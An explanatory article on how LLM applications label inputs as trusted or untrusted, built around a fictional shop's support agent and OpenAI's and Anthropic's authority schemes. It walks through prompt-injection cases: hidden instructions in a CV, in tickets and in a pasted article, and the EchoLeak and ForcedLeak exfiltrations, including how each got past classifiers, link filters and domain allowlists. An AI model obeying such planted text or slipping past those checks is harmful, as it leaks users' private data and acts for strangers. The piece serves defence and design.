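# Trusted and untrusted context in LLM applications: how inputs are labelled, how labels go wrong and how they are tested

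## What it means for an application to trust text

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now built into much other software, including email clients, coding tools and customer-service systems. These applications rarely send the model only what the user typed. They usually add the developer's instructions and any data the task needs, such as a web page, a stranger's email or a database row. A model's context is all the text and other data it receives for one response.

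Some of the text an LLM application reads comes from people who may direct the application, and some comes from people who may not. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager but potentially catastrophic from a stranger. A piece of text has authority if the application ought to follow the instructions in it. A trust label records whether a piece of context has this authority or is only material to process. These labels are hard to get right because of how a model takes in text and because people use the word "trusted" loosely.

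### How an application assembles a prompt

A fictional online shop has built a support assistant. Customers write by email or web form, and each message becomes a ticket. An employee opens the ticket and asks the assistant to deal with it. The assistant can read tickets, look up customer records (addresses, orders, payments) and search the internal wiki where staff keep refund rules and product notes. It can also send email and issue refunds. These abilities make it an agent, a model that can call tools and act on what they return. Sending email and issuing refunds are sensitive actions, meaning tool calls that can disclose data, spend money or change something outside the conversation.

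Suppose a ticket is about a broken kettle. The software starts the model's context with the developer's instructions, which set the tone of replies, cap refunds and describe the tools. It then adds the employee's request and the text of the ticket. The model responds with a call to the customer database, and the software runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. The next call fetches the wiki page on refunds, which the software adds in the same way. By the time the model drafts an email to the customer, its context contains text from the developer, the employee, the customer, the database and every colleague who has edited the wiki page.

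The software stores these pieces as a list of separate messages, each tagged with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that identifies its source. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, explains that the library converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Special marker tokens show where one message ends and another begins. The model then continues the sequence. Hugging Face's beginner lesson *Messages and Special Tokens* therefore treats the chat messages that people see on screen as an abstraction of the user interface.

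OpenAI (2025) gives a complete example in its guide to the prompt format of its gpt-oss models. The example starts with a system message, followed by the developer's instructions with a description of the available functions, and then a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. It then shows the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's output (20 degrees, sunny). All of these are joined into one string, and the model continues from the end of it. The marker that opens each message is also a token in that string, number 200006 in the model's vocabulary.

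The markers affect how a model performs because each model learned a convention in training. Hugging Face compares two chat models that were trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers. Either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Training can also teach a model an order of precedence among the roles, but the model can learn it imperfectly. Ye and colleagues found that when a passage's style and role tag conflict, style has more influence on how the model represents the passage's source.

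### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text that has no authority as an instruction. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

An injection is direct when the text comes from the person using the application. A shop employee would inject text directly by typing a message that got the assistant to exceed the developer's refund limit. An injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model has been given to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling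 the model to approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system they never had access to. A customer could do the same to the shop's assistant by hiding instructions in a ticket.

The assistant should still consider the requests in a ticket, because they show what the customer wants. When a customer writes "please refund me", the assistant should treat the sentence as evidence of what the customer wants, then decide on the refund by the rules the developer gave it. As Ye and colleagues put it, tool outputs "should inform but not command". A person at a service desk makes this distinction without thinking, but an honest request and an injected order look much alike to a model because they can share the same grammar and even the same words.

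The harm a prompt injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), who said that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that monitors an inbox. A phishing email written for the agent rather than a human reader could lead it to download malware.

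How often this happens outside laboratories is less clear. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) covers the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about, and they put prompt injection first for the third year running. A ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it off the list. OWASP's explanation is that teams spend heavily on defence, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the low count alone is equally consistent with attackers having had easier options.

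### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs query most databases in SQL. A website might build a query by pasting the name a visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, which in Willison's illustration deletes an entire table. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database engine treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

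In 2022 Willison noticed that applications were building prompts by joining strings, as careless applications build SQL queries. He hoped for a similar fix, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. The slots were only part of the interface, and the model behind them worked as before. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his 2022 post saying that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

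David C uses this observation to argue against the analogy itself. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Machines also process instructions and data differently in the systems targeted by two other old families of attack, cross-site scripting (which plants code in web pages) and buffer overflows (which overwrite a program's memory). In all three cases, engineers can find where instructions and data get mixed up and enforce the difference there. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. An LLM has no such place, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, including both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by scanning for injections, training models to put instructions ahead of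 anything in the data that resembles one, or marking which text is data. But these measures add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make, so they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

This shows that nobody can currently promise a model will never follow text from the wrong source, but how often a well-trained model will do so has to be measured. David C says there is "a good chance" that a proper fix will never come, which leaves open the possibility of one. The Australian Signals Directorate is more definite. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, it considers the problem unfixable and urges developers to place controls in the harness, the software around the model. Both positions lead developers to the same practice.

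David C also worries that engineers who know SQL injection will take the analogy to mean that prompt injection has a fix, and may buy a product that claims to be one. SQL injection did have a fix, but websites took years to adopt it. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and it took a long run of breaches to bring in better defaults. Developers are now adding LLMs to most kinds of application, and prompt injection has no complete fix.

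### The confused deputy

David C proposes another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, in place of code injection. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing file.

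The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users might have had good reason to write to that directory. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

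Hardy adds that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The support assistant could become unsafe in the same way. A version that only drafts replies for an employee to read can process tickets from strangers at modest risk. If the shop adds the refund tool and changes nothing else, any text in a ticket could lead the assistant to issue a refund.

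*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what changes when the deputy is an agent. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and shaped by a prompt. Authority passes through people, operators, other agents and outside services. The hostile request comes as a passage in a document or an email, whereas the Tymshare customer had to issue an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is making the call but cannot tell that a sentence in an email prompted it.

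David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" distinguishes it from the compiler in Hardy's case, whose programmers could find the line of code that wrote the debugging output and tie it to the customer's permissions. Nobody can find a comparable line in a model where the ticket's influence on a refund begins. Developers can therefore only reduce the chance of an injection and the damage it can do, chiefly by limiting the agent's actions in ways that do not depend on the model's judgement. David C advises assuming that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

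### Three meanings of "trusted"

So far, "trusted" has described text whose instructions the application may follow. Designers also use the word for text that is accurate and for text that the application may disclose. Text can have any one of these properties without the other two, as three examples from the shop show.

The developer's instructions have authority over the assistant, but they can contain facts that are out of date or confidential. Suppose they give a refund window of 30 days, which the shop has since cut to 14, and the amount below which staff do not check refunds for fraud, which customers must not learn. The shop's payment ledger is accurate, but the assistant should not take instructions from it, and the shop may not email one customer's payments to another. Suppose also that a customer pastes a public forum post into a ticket, and the post claims that the shop replaces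 broken kettles free for life. The assistant may quote the post to anybody because it is already public, but the claim is false and the assistant should not take instructions from the post's writer.

The three also fail in different ways, and OWASP lists the failures separately. By Coker's account, it ranks prompt injection first, the disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation seventh. A defence against one can do nothing against another. If a customer falsely writes that a kettle arrived broken, a filter that removes every instruction from the ticket would still let the lie through to the refund decision. OWASP's advice on misinformation includes grounding a model's output in authoritative, current sources, which for the shop would mean the wiki. That is sensible advice about facts, but if a programmer records it by marking the wiki "trusted", a colleague may later read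 the mark as permission to follow any instruction on any wiki page.

The wiki is a difficult case even for a careful designer, because its refund rules are supposed to influence what the assistant does. By telling the assistant to apply those rules, the developer has given the refund page some authority, but only over how refunds are handled. That authority would not extend to a line on the same page telling the assistant to email customer records somewhere.

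Whether an application may disclose information also depends on who is asking. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a logged-in employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can open the personnel database because it needs to for administrative work, but the employee cannot. In the paper's notation, the set R of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource includes (agent, database) but not (employee, database). An agent that answers the question becomes a confused deputy because it relies on its own permissions instead of checking the employee's. This can happen without any injection, since the employee is entitled to give the agent instructions and the salaries may be accurate. In the shop, the assistant may email a customer's address to that customer but not to anyone else, so a single "trusted" or "untrusted" mark on the record cannot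 settle whether the assistant may send it.

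## Listing every input and deciding who can write to it

Developers cannot label text they have overlooked, and teams often overlook what their tools return. tianpan.co's *Tool Outputs Are an Untrusted Channel Your Agent Treats as Trusted* (2026), a blog post for engineers, says most teams assume that attacks come from the user's prompt and that search results, inbox summaries, database rows and scraped pages are "just data". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that an agent's exposure to attack extends well beyond the user's prompt as it gains tools and outside data sources.

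### Making the inventory

An inventory records where each input enters the context, who can write to it, which trust label it gets as a result, and what the application may use it for.

A developer should start the list by logging the full context that the model receives for some real tasks and accounting for every part of it. For the broken kettle, the log would contain the ticket and other obvious messages, but also less obvious text such as tool descriptions, the filename of the customer's photo, and notes the assistant saved from an earlier ticket. A model can pick up an instruction from any of these. Some inputs, such as error messages, appear only when something goes wrong, so the developer has to look for them deliberately.

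The developer has to ask who can write to each field in a system, because the system's owner may not be the only one who can. A shop owns its customer database, but customers type their own names and delivery notes into it, while the shop's software produces the order totals in the same record. Text can also change on its way to the model. A colleague may add a paragraph to an email before forwarding it, and a program that shortens long tickets produces new text influenced by the customer's wording. Lecture slides on agent safety from UT Austin define indirect injection as an attack in which the attacker controls a file, issue, web page, email or tool output that the agent later reads. By that definition, anyone able to change the text matters, even if they have never done so.

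The developer labels an input trusted only if every person or program that can write to or alter any part of it has authority to direct the application. One outsider with write access makes the input untrusted, even if outsiders rarely write to it. Judging the input by its average content would be misleading because attackers choose where to write, and 999 honest tickets in 1,000 give no protection against the remaining one.

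Microsoft applies a similar rule in FIDES, a set of software components that track labels in an agent. FIDES marks the text of a public issue (a bug report or request that outsiders can file) as untrusted as soon as a tool returns it. When a tool combines several inputs, FIDES gives the output the most restrictive of their labels.

Applying the rule strictly can leave very little trusted input. A developer can increase the amount by splitting an input into parts with different writers, such as order totals and delivery notes, or by removing write access from people who don't need it. Contents that look harmless don't justify relabelling a source as trusted, because somebody could change them later.

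The trust label sets the most a text may do, and the developer decides how much of that the job requires. The assistant may use untrusted text only as information, unless someone with authority delegates some of that authority to the text. Trusted text may give instructions, but the job often doesn't require any. For example, order totals are trusted because only the shop's software writes them, but the assistant needs them only as figures. For the refund page, the developer records which subject its authority covers. Accuracy and confidentiality need separate entries, because the trust label doesn't show whether a text is accurate or confidential.

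### The support assistant's inventory

Suppose the shop has added two features since launch. The assistant can now follow parcels through a tracking tool that a courier company runs, and it can save notes for later tickets. Its inventory might look like this:

| Input | Who can write or alter it | Label | Permitted use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The shop's developers | Trusted | Instruct, within the model provider's rules | Nobody else can edit them |
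| Employee's typed request | The logged-in employee | Trusted | Instruct, within the developer's limits | The assistant works for the employee; pasted text keeps its original writer's label |
| Ticket text | Anyone who can email the shop or use its web form | Untrusted | Inform the assistant of what the customer wants | A customer may request a refund but not order one |
| Attachments and their file names | The same people | Untrusted | Inform | The sender chooses the file name as freely as the contents |
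| Order totals and dates | The shop's order software | Trusted | Inform | Refund decisions need the figures, which have no reason to instruct |
| Names and delivery notes in the customer record | Customers | Untrusted | Inform | Customers fill in these fields themselves |
| Refund page on the wiki | Every employee | Trusted, while only staff can change it | Instruct, on refunds only | The developer told the assistant to apply its rules |
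| Descriptions of the shop's own tools | The shop's developers | Trusted | Instruct, on how to call each tool | The people who write the main instructions also write these |
| Description of the tracking tool | The courier company | Untrusted | Inform the assistant of what the tool offers | The courier has no authority over the shop's assistant |
| Error messages | The software, and whoever wrote the input that a message repeats | Untrusted | Inform the assistant that a call failed | They often quote the text that caused the failure |
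| Saved notes and the assistant's earlier replies | The model, after reading tickets | Untrusted | Inform | A customer's words can survive in what the model writes |

Error messages are easy to mislabel because the shop's software produces them, but a customer may have written part of the text. For example, if a customer types a sentence into the box for an order number, the database may reject it and return an error that repeats it.

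The refund page counts as trusted only because every employee is already allowed to direct the assistant. Its least trusted writer might be a temporary warehouse worker, who could change the refund window for every customer at once. The shop can limit that damage by keeping the refund cap in the developer's instructions, which fewer people can edit.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

Model providers classify inputs in their own ways and train their models to follow those classifications, so a developer needs to know how the provider will treat each input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a detailed classification. OpenAI has revised the document several times, and the latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI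 Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

The edition of 27 October 2025 has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- **Root:** rules that come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. Most are prohibitions, and no message can override them. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.
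- **System:** rules from OpenAI that the company can vary, for example by product or by the user's age. It can send them in a system message.
- **Developer:** instructions from whoever is building on OpenAI's models.
- **User:** requests from the end user.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can displace. Someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

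Here only OpenAI writes system messages. With many other models the application's developer writes them, so a developer who moves between providers cannot assume that "system" means the same thing. The order has also changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, until September 2025 the top level was called Platform and ranked equally with System.

The class below the five levels has no authority. It contains tool messages, the assistant's earlier messages, and any quoted text, images or attached files, whoever sent them. One reason to include the assistant's messages is that developers can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

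To decide which instructions to follow, the model should first gather those in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, leaving out any text without authority. Each instruction has the authority level of its source. The model should then discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later one at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

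The model should therefore treat a source with low authority differently from a source with none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints, and a student demands the full solution. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student. If the developer had set no rule about solutions, the model should follow the student's request. An instruction on a web page should have no effect, even when nobody with authority has set a rule on the subject.

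Text without authority can still be useful as evidence, as another example shows. A developer asks the model to judge whether a comment on a blog post is spam, answering only yes or no, and puts the comment in quotation marks. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a sentence telling any language model reading it that the comment is relevant and not spam. The correct answer is yes. The model has to read the whole comment, including the sentence addressed to models, but should not let that sentence decide the classification. A careful human moderator would probably take it as further evidence of spam.

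### Formatting untrusted data

The model can treat a comment as quoted only if it can tell where the comment starts and stops. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in an untrusted_text block or, if none is available, in YAML, JSON or XML. The choice among these three formats depends on readability and on escaping, which means rewriting characters that have a special meaning in the format. In JSON, an unescaped quotation mark in a customer's message could end the value early and leave the rest of the message outside it. XML needs escaping too, while YAML uses indentation to mark structure.

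OpenAI warns that if a developer pastes outside text into the instructions without marking it off, the model may have extreme difficulty telling the two apart. An end user's own instructions can go in a user message without special quoting. However, OpenAI defines the user role as covering both what end users send and a "catch-all" for other data, so the role alone doesn't show that a user wrote the text.

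OpenAI also recommends describing each tool in enough detail for the model to judge how trustworthy its output is, how much of that output the user knows about, and what side effects a call could have. A model should behave differently in a terminal on the user's own computer than in a disposable test environment.

### Delegated authority

Text with no authority can gain some if a person with authority delegates it to the text. OpenAI illustrates this with a customer-service assistant for a company named Acme. The developer forbids free shipping and then quotes the customer's communication preferences. The developer tells the model to follow these preferences for style but to ignore anything in them that would change the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. When the customer asks for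 free shipping, the model should refuse and add the thank-you line.

OpenAI marks two other replies as wrong. One grants free shipping. The other refuses it but leaves out the thank-you, ignoring the part of the preferences that the developer did authorise. A filter that stripped every instruction from quoted text would make the second mistake. The delegation is narrow because it names both the source and the subject on which the model may follow it, and the delegation for the shop's refund page should be narrow in the same way.

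A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually expects it, without saying so, to follow the project's README, relevant code comments and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that tool outputs like these may have implicit authority. The model should follow instructions that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk, ignore clearly unrelated ones, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

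To judge what the user intends, the model should consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user knows about that text and controls it. OpenAI says an AGENTS.md file in the current project directory is probably more trustworthy than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and that the model should not trust a random web page at all. The programmer or a colleague probably wrote the project file, while the download could have come from many places and anyone can publish a web page.

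This comparison relies on who probably wrote the text, whereas the inventory covers everyone who could have written it. A programmer who has just copied a stranger's project to their computer also has an AGENTS.md file in the current directory, but the stranger wrote it, which is why project instruction files have become a point of failure. A model interpreting an unclear request can reasonably go by the likely writer, but a developer deciding which actions to permit should plan for the worst possible one.

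Even when a user explicitly delegates authority to a document, following it can become unsafe if the document later changes. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to apply the security procedures on an internal wiki page, which an attacker has since altered to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The user did authorise the page, but OpenAI wants the model to notice that these steps contradict ordinary security practice and ask before acting. That depends on the attacker's changes being conspicuous, and the model might mistake a subtler edit for a legitimate procedure.

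### What changed in October 2026

The 2026 edition gives more attention to memory. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the same revision, says the subsection also covers context from tools. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should not overgeneralise from such context, let it override the details of a request or reveal private information. This fits the shop's decision to have the assistant treat saved notes as information rather than instructions.

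Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main sources of risk in the document. The 2025 edition mentioned it only as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. But OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Developers who were relying on the model to be careful with irreversible actions have one more reason to enforce limits in software.

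Neither edition guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present. Training can lag behind a revision, teach behaviour that contradicts the text or leave unusual situations uncovered. OpenAI says the model should treat tool output as having no authority, but developers still have to find out how often it does.

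### Other published schemes

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution for its Claude models written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the operators who build applications on its models, and the users of those applications. Claude should trust operators roughly as an employee would trust a manager, and operators can give users as much trust as they have themselves. Documents, search results, tool outputs and other AI agents are not principals by default, so Claude should treat instructions from them as information.

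The constitution also distinguishes between following a person's instructions and caring about their interests. When the shop's assistant reads a customer's ticket for an employee, the customer is a third party. The assistant should not follow the customer's instructions, but it should still care whether the customer gets an honest answer. An "untrusted" label on the ticket doesn't show that the customer's interests still matter, and a developer could wrongly read it as permission to disregard them.

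The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, takes a narrower approach. A program that offers tools through MCP can attach annotations to them, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. The protocol's 2025 specification requires applications to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Here "untrusted" mostly means that an annotation may be inaccurate. If the courier marks its tracking tool as read-only, the shop should not drop an approval step on that basis, because the tool may still be able to change data.

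The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks recommends keeping external content separate and clearly marking it as untrusted. Its default, like that of the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes, is that outside material does not direct the model. The schemes differ more over exceptions. OpenAI relies on delegation by someone with authority, MCP on the identity of the server, and Anthropic largely on the model's judgement.

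### Two labels or a graded scale

A program can enforce two labels without interpreting anything. Microsoft describes an agent that reads a public issue and ends up posting the contents of a .env file, which often holds passwords, in a public comment. FIDES blocks calls to the comment tool while untrusted or private content is in the context, but the model can still summarise or classify the issue.

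A graded scale would make that refusal harder to define. If a source had a trust score of 0.6, somebody would have to choose and justify a cut-off for each tool. Attackers could also look for the highest-scoring source they can write to. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they acknowledge that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate and make most sense when errors have serious consequences. Both considerations favour two labels for sensitive actions.

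The case for grades of trust is strongest in coding. An agent that treats every project file as untrusted will ignore the build instructions the programmer wants it to follow, but if it trusts every file, anyone who contributes one can direct it. OpenAI's approach lets the model follow ordinary project instructions and stop at a risky one. It also avoids constant approval requests, which OpenAI warns could lead people to approve everything automatically.

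The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem because they mostly concern different decisions. Two labels suit the software that decides whether to allow a sensitive action, while grades help a model interpret text once the software has set those limits. Grades also help with accuracy. For example, Anthropic says it might give Claude more specific guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability.

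The shop doesn't need a middle grade between trusted and untrusted. Its one awkward input is the refund page, and calling that page "partly trusted" would leave its authority unclear. It works better to limit that authority to refunds. Coding agents may need something closer to a scale, because their users can't list in advance every file whose instructions they want followed.

### Whether the end user counts as trusted

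An application has to give its users some authority in order to take their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and OpenAI treats user and developer messages interchangeably unless a conversation contains both, in which case the developer's take precedence. The teams that tianpan.co describes are wrong to treat the user as the adversary and tool output as harmless. The application exists to serve ordinary users, while tool output may include text from a web page whose writer has no connection with the application.

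User messages still call for caution. OpenAI notes that users' goals may differ from the developer's. In one of its examples, a customer tells a car dealer's sales assistant to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the assistant should refuse. Users also send text they did not write and may not have read. In another example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with an unrelated request to search the user's email for sensitive information and forward it. The model should write the summary and ask the user about that request.

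These objections count against trusting a user without limit and against treating everything in a user message as the user's own words, but they don't show that the user's own requests lack authority. According to Newsroom America's summary of the 2026 Model Spec, developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the developers' constraints. So in the shop, an employee may ask the assistant to issue a refund but may not raise the cap.

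The answer also depends on who uses the application. Suppose the shop opens the assistant to the public through a chat window. Customers who used to write tickets are now users, and may ask about their own orders, choose the chat language or turn down a replacement kettle. They still may not approve their own refunds or see anyone else's address. The shop would need to redo its list of inputs before launch, because customers' text would now arrive in the user role, which employees used to have.

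## Internal sources that outsiders can write to

Outsiders can write to a company's mailbox, sales database and ticket queue, because the login on these stores only controls who can read them. Anybody can email the company, fill in its web form, open an issue on its public software project or send a calendar invitation, and the text ends up beside what the staff have written. Developers easily assume that a model can act on whatever is behind a login, but labelling a whole store trusted gives strangers authority over the application. In 2025 researchers demonstrated the consequences in products from Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub.

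### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, got data out through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions about their work. Copilot searches an employee's mailbox and OneDrive files, as well as internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It adds the results to the model's context and answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can email an employee, and Copilot would retrieve that email alongside internal documents.

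In Aim's demonstration, an email containing instructions sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover. The search retrieved the email, and the model followed the instructions by putting the most sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the researchers' server.

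A RAG search like this one typically ranks text by how well it matches the question. The sender of an email chooses what it is about, so a good match is no evidence that the sender is allowed to give the assistant instructions.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background. The technical accounts by Ravia and by Reddy and Gujral (2025), whose *EchoLeak* is a case study based on public information, are more specific. In both, the email enters the context when the employee asks Copilot a question.

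Microsoft had not simply left the mailbox unguarded. Copilot had several safeguards, and Aim found a way past each:

- **A classifier** screened incoming text for prompt injection. Aim wrote its email as though the instructions were for the employee, and the classifier let it through. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, since people email each other instructions all day.
- **A link filter** removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link.
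- **A content security policy**, which tells the browser where a page may load material from, limited images to approved domains. One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data could leave through that.
- **Source references** normally show the employee where an answer came from. The email could get Copilot to leave it out of them.

Approving the domain was much the same mistake as trusting the mailbox. Microsoft had approved the service because Microsoft ran it, but an outsider could supply the address it fetched.

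According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Access controls limited Copilot to what the employee was allowed to read, but they did not prevent the leak because the attack used the employee's permissions, which made Copilot another confused deputy.

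Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted input make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. "Trusted" here mostly means private, and people who write to a mailbox don't gain authority to instruct the model just because the mailbox is private.

### Why EchoLeak has two severity scores

The public record of the vulnerability, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists two scores on the ten-point Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both agree that the attack works over a network, is not complex, needs no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality.

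Microsoft's score and the database's differ on two points. Microsoft entered a low impact on integrity, meaning that an attacker might alter some data. It also entered a change of scope, which in CVSS means that the damage extends beyond what the vulnerable component's security authority controls. The database entered neither. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, the integrity impact alone would raise it to 8.2, and the two together give 9.3.

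So most of the gap comes from whether each scorer counted Copilot and the files it reads as one system or as separate systems. On the first view the damage stayed inside the system, while on the second a flaw in one system exposed another. Neither score measures how often anyone used the attack.

### Microsoft's repair

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security issues in May. Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because the problem was new, so it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the flaw to them.

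Customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which blocks one way for data to leave. They also mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of some contexts. This comes closer to correcting the label, but answers may then omit something useful from a supplier's email.

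Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, and Aim knew of no affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also assessed exploitation as "none" in the public record three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair in that the product was in use, but the exploit was a demonstration with no known victims. For this reason, Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence about attacks on agents and separates controlled results from confirmed incidents.

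After the repair closed one route into Copilot's data, researchers found another. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that could expose emails and authentication codes through a crafted link instead of an email. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

### ForcedLeak

The outsider in EchoLeak had to get a message into a mailbox that also held private correspondence. Companies using Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, by contrast, had deliberately invited the public to write to their databases. Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and leads (prospective customers). Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission in the company's database. Employees can then ask an agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to deal with a lead.

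Nytro's forum post *ForcedLeak* (2025) reproduces the report by Noma Labs, whose security researchers found the flaw. They submitted instructions through the form and then, acting as the employee, asked the agent to answer the lead's questions. The agent followed both the employee's request and the instructions in the form. It looked up other leads' email addresses and sent them out in a request for an image, much as Copilot had.

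The data got out because of a second misplaced trust. Salesforce's list of approved domains for images included one whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought that domain for five dollars. The domain had been safe when Salesforce approved it, but it stayed on the list after Salesforce no longer owned it. Many kinds of labels go out of date in this way.

Here too, the report describes only the researchers' own proof of concept. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 and warned that it could expose customer contacts, sales plans and internal communications. It also advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions. A form entry stays in the database, so instructions planted months ago can take effect when an employee next asks about that lead.

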